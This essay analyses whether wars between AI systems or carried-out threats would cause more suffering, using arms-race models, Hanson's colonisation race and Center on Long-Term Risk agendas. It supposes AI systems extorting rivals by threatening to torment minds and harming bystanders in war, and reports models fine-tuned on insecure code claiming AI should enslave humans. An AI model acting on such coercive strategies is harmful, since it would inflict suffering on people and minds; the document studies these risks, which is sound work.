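There are good reasons to doubt that damaged minds would last so long. A conqueror that wanted their computers would delete the minds or put them to work, because minds that did nothing useful would waste electricity. The war might also cut off their power. And random damage is more likely to stop an ordinary program than to leave it in distress.

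These objections are weaker for some kinds of mind and hardware. A neural network can often lose some of its connections and keep working less well, much as a person can survive a brain injury. A solar-powered computer in a remote orbit might be too small to be worth capturing for either side. Bostrom and Shulman also note that wider use of cryptography could make some things easier to hide. If the owner of an encrypted data centre died in the war, perhaps nobody else could find out what was happening inside.

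Undamaged minds could also suffer. A digital mind that depended on its owner for company and had no permission to switch itself off might run alone for thousands of subjective years if the owner disappeared. A simple timer that paused the mind after a month without contact would prevent this, so the length of its suffering could depend on whether someone had set one before the war.

It is far from certain that a war would leave any minds in this condition. But the suffering could last so long that a few rare cases might account for most of it in expectation.

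### Would the parties limit the war?

Human enemies often limit their wars, for example by sparing each other's cities, confining the fighting to one region or avoiding certain weapons. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein doubts that AI systems and humans could do the same in a war against each other.

Goldstein describes a game in which each side chooses between limited and total war. If both choose limited war, each gets 0.4. If both choose total war, each gets 0.1. If only one side chooses limited war, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. If q is the probability that the other side will choose limited war, then limited war is worth 0.4q and total war is worth 0.3q + 0.1(1 − q), so limited war is better only when q is above 50%.

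Each side can gain that confidence from a focal point, an option that each expects the other to choose because it stands out. Goldstein takes the idea from Schelling. People who will win a prize if they all choose the same positive number tend to choose 1, even without discussing it. In a war, a shoreline or the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons can be a focal point.

Many focal points work because both sides have something similar to lose. Goldstein quotes a 1962 speech in which Robert McNamara, then the US defense secretary, argued that aiming at the enemy's forces rather than its population would give the enemy a strong incentive to spare American cities. But AI systems might have no civilians, since any general-purpose system could join the fighting. Humans would then have no AI civilians to spare in return for the safety of their own.

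Other familiar limits on war might fail too. Humans might be unable to attack data centres inside cities without killing many people. AI systems might be immune to biological weapons and so have no reason of their own to fear them. Tit for tat, in which each side responds in kind, also fails if neither side can tell what a matching response would be.

Goldstein's argument is about wars between AI systems and humans, and much of it doesn't apply to wars between AI systems. Two AI systems, A and B, could both have factories, data centres and energy collectors, so A could spare B's power stations as long as B spared A's. They could also negotiate detailed limits instead of relying on limits that seem obvious. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that rivals could jointly build a "treaty bot" to enforce such an agreement, though a hidden flaw could defeat the bot, just as it could defeat a value handshake.

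Some AI systems would still have trouble finding limits that protect both sides equally. If one system ran in three enormous data centres and the other ran on a billion small devices, a promise to spare data centres would protect only the first. The first AI systems to fight each other would also have no precedents to follow.

A focal point is useful only if neither side gains by breaking a limit that the other respects. If total war against a restrained opponent were worth 0.5 instead of 0.3, it would be the better choice whatever the other side did. AI systems that could win with one surprise attack might face payoffs like these.

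Even if two AI systems limited their war, they might not protect anyone else. When human states spare each other's cities, they are protecting their own people. If neither AI system has a stake in the lives of people in a city between them, neither loses anything when the other bombs it. The systems would then have no reason to agree on protected zones for bystanders, even if they could easily agree to spare each other's factories.

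Agreements between warring AI systems to spare infrastructure could unintentionally help or harm bystanders. If both sides hoped to capture a city's power stations, they might agree not to bomb them, and the city's water pumps would keep running until the winner took the electricity for itself. But an agreement to leave data centres intact could harm the digital minds inside, because each side would then have more reason to take over the computers by deleting or altering those minds.

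If A cared about the inhabitants and B didn't, A could offer B something for their safety, such as a mining station. But B would learn from the offer that it could influence A by hurting them. B might then threaten the city to get a second mining station, and if it carried out the threat, the inhabitants' suffering would no longer be a side effect.

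## Resources spent on arms

War also uses up energy, materials and computing power that the parties could have spent on something else. Solar collectors that power a weapons factory can't power a hospital or a data centre full of digital minds at the same time. The loss can be enormous even if the fighting destroys very little, and rivals that arm themselves can bear much of it without ever going to war. But the loss may not increase suffering, because the parties might otherwise have used the resources to run minds that suffer.

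### A model of the choice to arm

In *Economics of Conflict* (2007), Garfinkel and Skaperdas review economic models in which parties choose between producing things and seizing them. They trace the idea to Trygve Haavelmo, who modelled it in 1954 and had almost no followers until Jack Hirshleifer and Herschel Grossman led a revival decades later. The models fit AI systems about as well as states, because they assume only that each party wants more resources and that no higher authority can enforce a promise not to fight.

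Suppose n AI systems each have R units of resources. Each spends g units on arms and puts the rest to productive use. They then fight, and the winner takes everything that the systems did not spend on arms. A contest success function is a formula that turns each side's arms into its chance of winning. The most common one gives system i a chance of

pᵢ = gᵢᵐ / (g₁ᵐ + g₂ᵐ + … + gₙᵐ).

The exponent m measures how decisive an advantage in arms is. If a system has twice the arms of its only opponent, its odds of winning are 2ᵐ to 1. Its chance of winning is therefore 59% if m is 0.5, 67% if m is 1, and 80% if m is 2, with luck playing a smaller part as m rises. The exponent is separate from the chance that any one battle eliminates a side, which affects how long the war lasts.

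Suppose two systems have 100 units each and m is 1. If neither bought arms, each would expect 100 units. But a system that spent one unit while the other spent nothing would be certain to win the remaining 199, so each has a reason to arm. If both spent 20, each would expect 80, but either could raise its spending to 30 and expect 90. This incentive to spend more disappears only when both spend 50, which uses up half of their combined resources. Each then expects 50 units, and would expect about 49 if it alone spent 40 or 60 instead.

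The general result comes from weighing the benefit of slightly more arms against the cost. System i expects to win

Vᵢ = pᵢ × (nR − g₁ − g₂ − … − gₙ).

If all the systems spend the same amount g, each has a 1/n chance of winning n(R − g). One more unit of arms raises a system's chance of winning by about m(n − 1)/(n²g). It also makes the prize one unit smaller, which costs the system 1/n of a unit on average. In equilibrium, where no system can gain by changing its spending alone, the benefit and the cost are equal:

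[m(n − 1)/(n²g)] × n(R − g) = 1/n.

Multiplying both sides by ng gives m(n − 1)(R − g) = g, so each system spends the share

g/R = m(n − 1) / (1 + m(n − 1)).

For two systems, the share is m/(1 + m), the formula that Garfinkel and Skaperdas give. The table shows how the share changes with m and the number of systems.

| m | Chance of winning with twice a single opponent's arms | Share spent by two systems | Share spent by ten systems |
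|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 1/3 | 9/11 |
| 1 | 67% | 1/2 | 9/10 |
| 2 | 80% | 2/3 | 18/19 |

Ten systems spend so much on arms because each bears only a small share of the resulting loss. When one system moves a unit from production to arms, it shrinks a prize that it has only a 10% chance of winning, so nine-tenths of the expected loss falls on its rivals.

When the prize has a fixed size, each system bears the full loss from its own arms spending. If two systems fight over an unclaimed asteroid belt worth 200 units and m is 0.5, each spends 25 units on arms, compared with 33 when they fight over each other's output.

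The systems can also start with unequal resources. If A has 140 units, B has 60 and m is 1, each still spends 50, so B devotes 83% of its resources to arms and A only 36%. Hirshleifer called this tendency the paradox of power. If everyone's property were secure, B would have 60 units and A would have 140, but with the arms race each expects 50. A weak system might therefore have little interest in disarmament, since it loses much less from the arms race. Garfinkel and Skaperdas warn that the result may not hold if each side's production has diminishing returns.

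Being good at peaceful work can be a disadvantage. Suppose A and B have equal resources, but A produces four times as much as B with each unit that it doesn't spend on arms. A gives up more output for each unit it spends on arms, so B arms twice as heavily and wins two times out of three.

### Why states spend far less

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) estimates that world military spending in 2025 was $2,887 billion, or 2.5% of the world's output. The United States spent 3.1% of its output and China an estimated 1.7%. If 190 equal states behaved like the systems in the model with m = 1, they would spend more than 99% of their output on arms.

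Countries at war come closer to the model, though not consistently. Ukraine's spending rose from an estimated 3.7% of its output in 2016 to 40% in 2025, which is between the 1/3 and 1/2 that the model gives for two parties. The 40% excludes financial military aid from abroad, which SIPRI counts as spending by the donor. Russia, its opponent, spent an estimated 7.5%. Even governments that are rearming plan to stay far below the model's figures. NATO members agreed in June 2025 to raise their target from 2% of output to 5% by 2035 (Lopes da Silva, Tian and colleagues, 2026).

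Luck in battle can't explain the gap. Two equal states would spend 2.5% only if m were about 0.026, and a state with twice its enemy's arms would then have just a 50.4% chance of winning, which is an implausibly small advantage. But Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of contest success functions when they wrote, so nobody can look up the right value of m.

A better explanation is that a conqueror can't take everything. Much of a modern country's wealth lies in its people's skills and in organisations that would fall apart under occupation. If two equal states can seize only a fraction s of each other's output, and m is 1, the share of output each spends on arms in the model's equilibrium falls to s/2. If 5% of their output could be seized, each would spend 2.5% on arms.

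This protection might be much weaker for AI systems. Bostrom and Shulman point out that an attacker can replace a population of digital minds and keep its hardware running. Energy collectors and mines would also be useful to any owner. If a conqueror could take 80% of a rival's output, two equal systems would spend 40% of their output on arms.

Strong defences also reduce spending. Garfinkel and Skaperdas discuss contest functions in which a defender has the advantage over an attacker with the same arms. Suppose each of two equal systems uses its arms both to protect its own output and to attack the other's. If m is 1 and an equally armed defender wins with probability d, the equilibrium share is

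2(1 − d) / (1 + 2(1 − d)).

The share of resources spent on arms is 1/2 if attackers and defenders are evenly matched, and 1/6 if defenders win 90% of the time. For the share to be 2.5%, defenders would have to win almost 99% of the time. Oceans and nuclear weapons may give some states that much protection, but many of their neighbours have neither.

This works only if both sides are hard to attack. Suppose instead that a single fight decides everything, and that A would win it 90% of the time if the two sides had equal arms. They would still spend half of their combined resources on arms. A would spend only 25 of its 100 units, B would spend 75 to catch up, and A would win 75% of the time.

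States also belong to alliances and follow some shared rules. According to Garfinkel and Skaperdas, conflict tends to be less severe when parties form groups than when each fights alone, though members of a group may still quarrel over the winnings. In the model, if m were 1, ten systems would cut their arms spending from 90% to 50% by forming two stable alliances that each acted as a single party.

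Part of the gap comes from the model's assumption that the ratio of arms decides the outcome, so an unarmed party always loses to one with a single gun. Hirshleifer's *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* compares this with a formula that uses the difference in arms, under which an unarmed party keeps some chance of winning. Under that formula, two unarmed systems with equal resources would stay unarmed if a system that spent everything on arms had no more than a 73% chance of beating an unarmed rival, because the extra chance of winning would not make up for the smaller prize.

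Military budgets also leave out much of what people spend on conflict. In *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025) count as conflict any interaction in which parties pay for inputs that work against each other. They find that the cost of such conflict considerably exceeds estimates of traditional deadweight losses, the waste that economists usually attribute to things like taxes and monopolies. An AI system might devote substantial resources to inspecting its rivals' software or hiding its own, without counting either as arms.

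### Whether ten rivals would last

A world in which ten AI systems each spend 90% of their resources on arms might not last long. A system that needs 15% of its resources to keep running couldn't match that spending. Hirshleifer (1995) argues in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* that a group without a ruler is stable only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns and incomes stay above the minimum needed to survive. Otherwise it may dissolve into disorder or give way to a hierarchy. If one system came to rule the others, it might need far fewer weapons.

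Timing could decide the contest before the parties' budgets mattered. In a draft on whether the future will contain one superintelligence or several, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe a model in which the first powerful AI system defeats the second if its attack is ready before the second's defence. Suppose the second system appears 15 days after the first and needs 3 days to prepare its defence. It survives if the first system needs 30 days to prepare an attack, but not if the first needs only 6. Arms spending would be a short burst if the first system won this quickly, but a long standoff could follow if the second prepared its defence in time.

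Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite work suggesting that cyber attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little, and that defenders may have it when both invest a lot. If a program has 100 flaws and each side finds one at random, there is a 1% chance that the defender has fixed the flaw the attacker found. If the defender finds and fixes all 100, the attacker has none left to exploit. Two AI systems might therefore spend heavily on security until their software had hardly any flaws left, and much less afterwards.

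### The cost of armed peace

Rivals can incur most of these losses without fighting. Suppose A and B each produce 100 units a year and agree to divide whatever they don't spend on arms in proportion to their chances of winning a war. If either disarmed, its share would fall. With m = 1, each therefore spends 50 units a year on arms, the same as if it expected to fight. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's account, arms can serve as a bargaining tool and a deterrent even if war never comes, and how much the parties buy depends on their rules for dividing resources. A rule that always gave each side half of what remained would remove this reason to arm, but only if neither side could break it by force.

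The political scientists James Fearon and Andrew Coe have stressed that armed peace uses up resources, and if it uses enough, war can look like the better option. Suppose A and B each produce 100 units a year and spend half on arms. A war would use up two years of each side's output, and the winner would then own everything and need no arms. Over ten years, each system expects 500 units from armed peace. War gives it an even chance of 200 units a year for eight years, which is worth 800 on average. War is better for both sides if they care about more than the next four years. If arms took only 2.5% of output, they would have to look more than 80 years ahead before war became worthwhile.

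The two sides would do even better to disarm and keep 1,000 units each over the ten years. If they could trust each other to disarm, the war would be a costly conflict in Clifton's sense, because both would be giving up something better. If their only alternative to war is armed peace, the war is not a costly conflict, and better bargaining over the terms of that peace might not prevent it.

How much suffering a war causes also depends on how much arms production there would have been in peacetime. If the weapons factories would have run at the same rate anyway, the war adds only the suffering from the fighting itself. A war could even reduce total suffering by ending an arms race that would otherwise have continued for millions of years.

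### A race for unclaimed stars

Rivals could waste resources on a larger scale by racing to claim the stars. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models such a race and describes what a wave of colonists would look like after expanding for a very long time. In the model, colonists land at "oases" such as stars, build up their resources, and launch "seeds" that try to settle new oases further out. Whoever reaches an oasis first keeps it, and nobody can enforce a claim to one that is still empty.

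The colonists at the front end up using almost all their growth to stay there. Suppose a colony can build 1,000 seeds and one in ten survives the journey. The 100 survivors would give it far more descendants than it needs to keep its place at the front, so a rival could pull ahead by launching earlier with fewer seeds or by sending them further at greater risk. That opportunity disappears only when, on average, just one of a colony's seeds survives to settle a new star. In this example, the colony would then lose 999 seeds for every star it claimed.

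Competition also makes durable seeds extremely valuable. If a seed faces the same risk of destruction in every light year it travels, a colony at the front would accept a million seeds that penetrate space twice as well in place of a trillion ordinary ones, or a thousand that penetrate it four times as well.

The race would not use up all resources. Hanson compares it to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. The colonists want resources that support rapid growth, so they might ignore most of a star's light or mass if collecting it took too long. A slower second wave could use the resources the first wave left in the regions it reached, though Hanson calculates that at less than 79% of the first wave's speed, it would have covered less than half as much space.

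This depends on the colonists having varied or changeable values, acting independently, and competing for long enough that the fastest strategy becomes dominant at the front. If they coordinated, they could agree to travel more slowly and waste fewer seeds. In a later essay, Hanson (2008) makes colonists' behaviour depend on how strongly they coordinate. A single AI system that sent out faithful copies of itself would have no reason to race them.

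Secure property rights would also remove much of the reason to hurry. Suppose ten AI systems divided the galaxy's stars among themselves before launching any seeds. Each could send slow, well-shielded seeds. Half of these might arrive, so each system would need about two seeds per star instead of 1,000. The agreement would be hard to enforce, because a cheat travelling at nearly the speed of light would arrive soon after any warning. The other systems might have to deter cheating by threatening whatever the cheat had left at home.

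Strong defences save resources in contests between neighbours who already hold territory, but they can waste resources in this race for unclaimed territory. Hanson leaves out the resources needed to defend an oasis and assumes that its first occupant keeps it, which amounts to a perfect defence. Because nobody needs weapons to hold an oasis under this assumption, everyone wants to arrive first. If newcomers could easily evict the occupants, being first would be worth less, and the colonists would put more of their resources into arms instead.

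Racing also needn't determine what happens to the stars afterwards. An AI system could tell its colonies to race only while there were empty stars within reach, and then to use what was left for whatever it really valued. More would be left if most of the useful resources could only be used slowly. Hanson instead expects colonists who fall behind to keep their ancestors' preferences and hurry after the front.

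There is no evidence that such a race has ever taken place. Hanson suggests that one could have passed through our part of space and left our solar system untouched, but acknowledges that astronomers' observations aren't puzzling if civilisations that colonise space are very rare.

### Does diverting resources raise suffering?

The effect on suffering depends on what happens to each unit of resources in war and in peace. If a war diverts D units to arms, suffering changes by

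D × (a − b + r),

where a is the average suffering that a unit causes when it goes to arms, b is the suffering it would have caused in peaceful use, and r is the suffering that relief paid for with it would have prevented. If the result is negative, diversion reduces suffering.

The values of a and b depend partly on the sentient share, the fraction of resources or computation that runs sentient processes. Suppose, for illustration, that a war diverts 100 units of resources from peaceful use to arms, that all sentient processes suffer equally, and that the sentient share is 1% in arms and 2% in peaceful use. Without relief, the war reduces suffering, because one unit runs suffering processes instead of two. But suppose the parties would otherwise have spent one of the 100 units on relief, and that this would have prevented as much suffering as five units of suffering processes cause. The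 war then increases suffering by the equivalent of four units. Even a small relief budget can therefore determine whether a war increases or reduces suffering, if relief works well.

Among humans, military spending can compete with relief. Tian and Liang (2025) warn in *Rebalancing Military Spending Towards Achieving Sustainable Development* that it can divert money from social programmes, slow economic growth and increase inequality. An AI system that cared about suffering might likewise have to choose between buying missile interceptors and helping a city without clean water. A system indifferent to suffering would have spent nothing on relief anyway, so buying arms would not reduce its aid to the city.

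Sentient minds could make up a larger or smaller share of arms work than of peaceful work. Some weapons might need flexible, possibly sentient controllers, while bomb casings and armour contain no minds. If the parties would otherwise have used the metal and energy to build computers that run suffering minds, making more armour would reduce suffering.

How arms spending affects total suffering depends heavily on what the resources would be used for in peacetime, as Tomasik's work on space colonisation shows. He gave about a 70% chance that colonisation by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it reduces, ignoring happiness. His main reason is that life on planets uses only a tiny fraction of its stars' energy. He expects colonists to capture far more of it and run vastly more computation, some of which would probably involve suffering. He gives about a 30% chance that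 technological development would prevent more suffering than it causes, for example because colonists might rescue suffering animals on other planets.

Suppose a war stops such a colonisation and turns all its resources into arms. The war would then reduce suffering only if the arms caused less suffering than the colonies would have. Arms can't cause less than zero suffering, so this is possible only in the 70% of cases where colonisation would have increased suffering. If Tomasik is right, the war therefore has at most about a 70% chance of reducing suffering by diverting resources.

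A 70% chance that colonisation would increase suffering doesn't show that diverting resources from it to arms would reduce suffering on average. If colonisation would add one unit of suffering in the bad cases and prevent one unit in the good ones, stopping it would prevent 0.4 units on average, before counting any suffering in the arms work. But if colonisation would prevent three units in the good cases, stopping it would add 0.2 units on average. Stopping it adds suffering on average once the good cases prevent more than about 2.3 times as much as the bad cases add.

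Tomasik's estimate is one person's judgement, last updated in 2019, and it concerns colonisation by humans or their descendants. Rival AI systems might use the stars quite differently. He thinks an AI whose only goal was making paperclips would probably still need scientists, robots and experiments, and so might cause a great deal of suffering. He expects some such systems to cause significantly more suffering than an AI with humane values would, and others to cause less.

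Resources that a war leaves unused may also go to someone else. Tomasik gives the example of a region where human colonisation would cause half as much suffering as alien colonisation. It is better for humans to take the region first if the chance that aliens would arrive later is above 50%. Similarly, if two fairly humane AI systems exhausted themselves in a war, an indifferent third system might take over the stars they could no longer reach. No one could recover the energy they had already turned into weapons and waste heat.

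How long resources are diverted to arms matters more than how much is diverted in any one year. Suppose two systems spend half the Sun's output on a war that lasts a century, then return to their previous plans. The Sun will shine for about another five billion years, so the war would use only about one part in 100 million of its remaining output. Their decisions about the rest would matter far more than whether the lost part would have run suffering minds or been used to relieve suffering. A permanent armed peace could consume half of all resources, so that is where it matters most whether diverting resources to arms increases or reduces suffering.

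These calculations leave out happiness. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* accepts that suffering risks belong in any discussion of humanity's future in space, but warns that taking the sceptics too seriously could delay or prevent human flourishing there. In an article for Nautilus, Torres cites Bostrom's view that failing to colonise space would be tragic because trillions of worthwhile lives would never exist, and asks whether those lives would be worthwhile. If most of them would be, a war that used up the resources they needed could be a disaster even if it reduced total suffering.

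## How war suffering compares with carried-out threats

The Center on Long-Term Risk has suggested that strategic threats against altruistic values may be among the largest sources of expected suffering. Such threats exploit a party's concern for others, as when A threatens to torment minds because B cares about them. Expected suffering is the sum of the suffering in each possible outcome multiplied by that outcome's probability, so an unlikely catastrophe can count for more than a smaller one that is almost certain. If the suggestion is right, the harm AI systems do on purpose may matter more than the side effects of their wars.

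### What the Center has said more recently

Neither the suggestion nor an overview of the Center on Long-Term Risk's work on conflict compares threats with the side effects of war. The overview claims more broadly that several agential s-risks are among the largest s-risks in expectation. Agential s-risks include sadism and revenge as well as threats.

The Center on Long-Term Risk still focuses on deliberate suffering, but now considers more ways it might arise. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda*, an earlier plan for the Center's experiments, concentrated on conflict between AI systems. The Center's *2025 Plans* still describes conflict as a major risk factor for s-risks. By the end of that year, its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* also identified malicious "personas", bundles of tendencies that usually occur together, such as spite and a readiness to punish, as an especially worrying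 kind of failure. The Center's *Model Persona Research Agenda*, from 2026, still focuses mainly on deliberately created suffering but also covers AI systems that would want to cause it outside any conflict.

Experiments on current models help explain the interest in personas. Researchers trained language models on the narrow task of writing insecure code, and some of the models then claimed that AI should enslave humans. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's summary, as many as 50% of responses were misaligned in some cases. But a model that writes about enslaving people hasn't given up anything to hurt them, so this is weak evidence about how often advanced AI systems would carry out threats.

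The Center still works on threats. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* proposes ways to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems, including surrogate goals that would deflect threats. But the introductions to the two 2026 agendas don't repeat the suggestion that threats may be among the largest sources of expected suffering, and the agenda on personas says that no specific path to catastrophe stands out as particularly likely. The Center's priorities couldn't establish whether war or carried-out threats would cause more suffering anyway, because the Center also considers how easy a problem is to solve and how many other people are working on it.

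### Why threats might cause more suffering

*Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought's essay on whether groups with different values could reach a very good future through trade, gives an example that shows why threats could be so harmful. Alice wants resources from Bob. Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't, so she can threaten to mistreat a great many animals unless he gives her the resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice.

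Alice has no reason to cause harm that Bob doesn't mind, so almost all the resources she uses to carry out the threat could go toward causing suffering. Suppose, for illustration, that she uses 100 units of resources, all to run minds in agony. A war might also use 100 units, but only 1% of them might run sentient processes, and these might suffer a tenth as intensely on average. The threat would then cause 1,000 times as much suffering as the war.

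Forethought argues that carried-out threats could destroy most of the future's value even if they used only a small fraction of its resources. This would follow if bad things weigh more heavily than good ones, or if they take far fewer resources to create than any good things that could make up for them. But this argument concerns the value of the future as a whole and doesn't compare threats with war. Forethought also says it hasn't studied threats in depth. There is little public writing on them, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

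A threatener can also adjust the harm to suit its target. Suppose A wants a mining station worth 10 units to B. If B minds the torment of one mind as much as losing one unit, A can threaten to torment 11 minds. If B cares only a thousandth as much, A has to threaten 11,000. A target that cares slightly about suffering could therefore attract a much larger threat than one that cares deeply, unless A can threaten something else that B values more.

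However, a successful threat needs no torment, and a sensible threatener would avoid making threats that it expected to end in an expensive punishment.

How much comfort this offers depends on the cost of the punishment. Suppose the station is also worth 10 units to A, the threat has a probability q of winning it, and punishing a refusal would cost A c units. The threat is worth making if

10q > c(1 − q).

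If the punishment takes one unit, A comes out ahead on average even when 90% of such threats fail. If it takes 90 units, more than 90% of the threats have to succeed for A to gain. Either way, the threat is worthwhile only if the average amount A uses on punishment, c(1 − q), is less than the 10 units it hopes to win, so a threatener that judged its chances correctly would never use more than that on average.

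Threateners might misjudge their chances, for example if A commits to punishing any refusal before it learns that B has committed to refusing any threat. The Center on Long-Term Risk's overview adds that the two could disagree about how credible a threat is, so that B refuses because it thinks A is bluffing. A could also punish B in the mistaken belief that B broke an agreement. The overview compares this danger to the false warning of a nuclear launch that Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had to assess.

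Even successful threats can lead to suffering indirectly. Forethought warns that people with the right moral views may be less willing to threaten others, and could lose most of their resources to extortion without anyone carrying out a threat. If they would have used those resources to relieve suffering, more suffering goes unrelieved. But that suffering results from threats that succeed, so it doesn't count as harm from carried-out threats.

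### Why war might cause more suffering

War can cause suffering even if none of the parties cares about suffering. If system A wants only paperclips and system B wants only spaceships, A gains nothing by threatening to torment minds, so it would threaten B's shipyards instead. A war between them could still make their own programs and any bystanders suffer.

For a threat to result in deliberate suffering, the target has to care about suffering, a rival has to discover this and be willing to exploit it, the target has to refuse the demand, and the rival has to carry out the threat. If the chances of these four steps are 50%, 50%, 20% and 20%, each assuming the earlier steps have happened, the overall chance is 1%. These numbers are illustrative, and breaking an event into enough steps can make almost anything look unlikely. The parties might also make hundreds of threats, and carrying out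 just one would cause deliberate suffering.

War can also use far more resources than carrying out a threat. In the simplest model of arming, two equal rivals each devote half their resources to arms, whereas a threatener needs only enough resources to make refusal unattractive. A small group might be able to frighten a large civilisation by tormenting minds on a few computers, but it could hardly fight a war against that civilisation with so few resources.

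But nobody directs a war's resources towards suffering. Most of the energy might go into engines, armour and explosives, which can't feel anything. An engineer has no reason to make a missile controller suffer more than its job requires, while a threatener wants its victims to suffer as much as it takes to sway the target. If controllers that don't suffer turned out to need few resources, a war could use up half of all resources and cause almost no suffering outside the populations caught in it.

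Threats could also be common in places that never go to war. A shared legal system might prevent invasions, but Forethought thinks it isn't obvious that all parties would accept a system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would be stable. The total harm from threats might therefore include thousands of years of extortion in an otherwise peaceful civilisation.

### A formula for the comparison

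To compare the two sources, one can estimate each of them as

expected suffering = probability × resource share × sentient share × intensity × duration.

The probability is the chance that the war or the carried-out threat happens. The resource share is the fraction of all available resources it uses, and the sentient share is the fraction of those resources that runs sentient processes. Intensity is how badly these processes suffer on average, counting time without suffering as zero.

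Let P, R, S, I and T stand for these five quantities in a war, and let p, r and t be the probability, resource share and duration of a carried-out threat. It is convenient to set the threat's sentient share and intensity to 1, so that I becomes the intensity of war suffering relative to that of the threat's victims. War then causes more expected suffering when

P × R × S × I × T > p × r × t.

If both last equally long, the durations cancel out. Dividing both sides by P × R gives

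S × I > (p × r) / (P × R).

The right-hand side is the threshold that the war's sentient share multiplied by its relative intensity must exceed for war to be worse than carried-out threats. The table gives this threshold for two cases, using illustrative numbers rather than estimates.

| | Large war, small threat | Small war, large threat |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a carried-out threat | 1% | 1% |
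| Resources used by the threat | 1% | 10% |
| Probability of war | 10% | 1% |
| Resources used by the war | 50% | 0.1% |
| Threshold for S × I | 0.002 | 100 |

With a large war and a small threat, the threshold for S × I is (0.01 × 0.01) / (0.10 × 0.50) = 0.002. If, for example, 1% of the war's resources ran sentient processes that suffered on average half as intensely as the threat's victims, S × I would be 0.005, and the war would cause 2.5 times as much expected suffering as the threat.

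A more cautious assumption about sentience reverses the result. Suppose half of the war's resources run controllers like those in the earlier illustration, which had a 1% chance of being sentient and spent 10% of their time in a bad state. The expected sentient share is 0.5%. If their distress is as intense as the victims' while it lasts, the relative intensity is 10%, and S × I is 0.0005. The threat would then cause four times as much expected suffering as the war.

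With a small war and a large threat, the threshold is (0.01 × 0.10) / (0.01 × 0.001) = 100. The sentient share can't be more than 1. If war never hurts anyone more intensely than a threatener hurts its victims, the relative intensity can't be more than 1 either, so war can't reach the threshold. Even if all the war's resources ran minds in as much agony as the victims, threats would still cause 100 times as much expected suffering.

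The relative intensity could exceed 1 if the threatener chose a mild punishment, which might happen if B were so sensitive to suffering that the prospect of a million slightly bored minds would make it give in. But for the war to be worse in this case, its sentient processes would have to suffer more than 100 times as intensely as those minds, even if all the war's resources went to sentient processes.

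If both cases are equally plausible, the correct comparison averages the expected suffering across them. That average is (0.0001 + 0.001) / 2 = 0.00055 for threats and about 0.025 × S × I for war. War is therefore worse in expectation when S × I exceeds about 0.022, which could happen if, say, 5% of a war's resources ran processes that suffered half as intensely as the victims. Averaging the two thresholds instead would give about 50 and wrongly imply that threats are always worse.

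### Assumptions that favour threats

Setting the threat's sentient share to 1 assumes that its victims can definitely suffer. If those victims are digital minds, people who doubt that missile controllers are sentient may have to doubt that the victims are too. If the victims also have only a 1% chance of being sentient, the threshold for a large war and a small threat falls from 0.002 to 0.00002. The controllers' value is still 0.0005, so the war goes from causing a quarter of the threat's expected suffering to causing 25 times as much.

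A threatener could remove much of the doubt about whether its victims can suffer by choosing them carefully. It could hurt animals, as in Forethought's example, or minds copied in detail from human brains. But it only needs to convince the target that the victims can suffer. If the target wrongly believes this about a program, the threatener might run trillions of copies of it as a punishment and cause no suffering.

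The formula also assumes that a large amount of mild suffering can add up to more than a small amount of severe suffering, which some people reject. The Center on Long-Term Risk's beginner's guide describes views on which some forms of suffering have "lexical priority", so that no amount of anything less serious can outweigh them. On such a view, one tortured mind might matter more than a trillion slightly distressed missile controllers. The comparison would then depend only on how much of the worst kind of suffering each source caused, and a war that burned cities could cause a lot of it.

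Changing one number while holding the others fixed is also risky, because one trait in an AI system can affect several of them. Taylor lists traits that could contribute to s-risks, including a tolerance for risk, a tendency to make large threats, and punitiveness, meaning a tendency to punish wrongdoers disproportionately. A risk-tolerant AI system would be more willing to gamble on a war or on a threat that might fail. Punitiveness could make punishments larger and longer, and could also lead to war if the other side fought back.

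### Threats carried out during a war

Parties at war may also carry out threats against each other, which makes it easy to count the same suffering twice. If "AI conflict" is used in the beginner's guide's sense, the suffering in an estimate might come mostly from carried-out threats, with little from the side effects of fighting.

Suppose a war causes 100 units of suffering, 30 of which come from a punishment that A inflicts because B refused a demand. Threats carried out in peacetime cause another 20. The side effects of war then cause 70 units and carried-out threats cause 50, for a total of 120. Someone who compared all 100 units of war suffering with the 50 from threats would count the 30 twice and get a total of 150 instead of 120.

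Resources must also be divided between war and carried-out threats. If a war uses 50% of all resources, and the parties use a fiftieth of that to torment minds as a punishment, the formula should assign 49% to the war and 1% to the threat. A single act may also need dividing, as when A punishes B by destroying factories that B values, along with workers that B doesn't value.

The probabilities overlap as well, because war may make threats more likely. If there is a 10% chance of war, a 20% chance of a carried-out threat if war happens, and a 1% chance if it doesn't, the total chance of a carried-out threat is

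0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 2.9%.

More than two-thirds of that risk depends on the war. Preventing war might be the best way to reduce suffering in this situation, even though threats could cause more of it than the side effects of war. In the example with 120 units, preventing the war would avoid 100, and preventing every carried-out threat would avoid 50. These add up to more than 120 because either measure would prevent the punishment during the war.

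A carried-out threat can also lead to war. If B responds to a punishment by invading A, the suffering of B's missile controllers is still a side effect of fighting. Classifying suffering by its purpose keeps the totals for war and carried-out threats separate, but a history of how the war began would have to include the threat and the punishment.

### When one lasts longer than the other

A war and a punishment are unlikely to last equally long, so the threshold is multiplied by the punishment's duration divided by the war's. If the large war lasts a century and the small threat's punishment lasts a year, the threshold falls from 0.002 to 0.00002. If the punishment instead lasts 10,000 years, the threshold rises to 0.2.

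The small war could cause more suffering than the large threat only by lasting much longer. Even if all of the war's resources ran minds in as much pain as the threat's victims, it would have to last more than 100 times as long as the punishment. With the controllers' value of 0.0005 for S × I, it would have to last more than 200,000 times as long.

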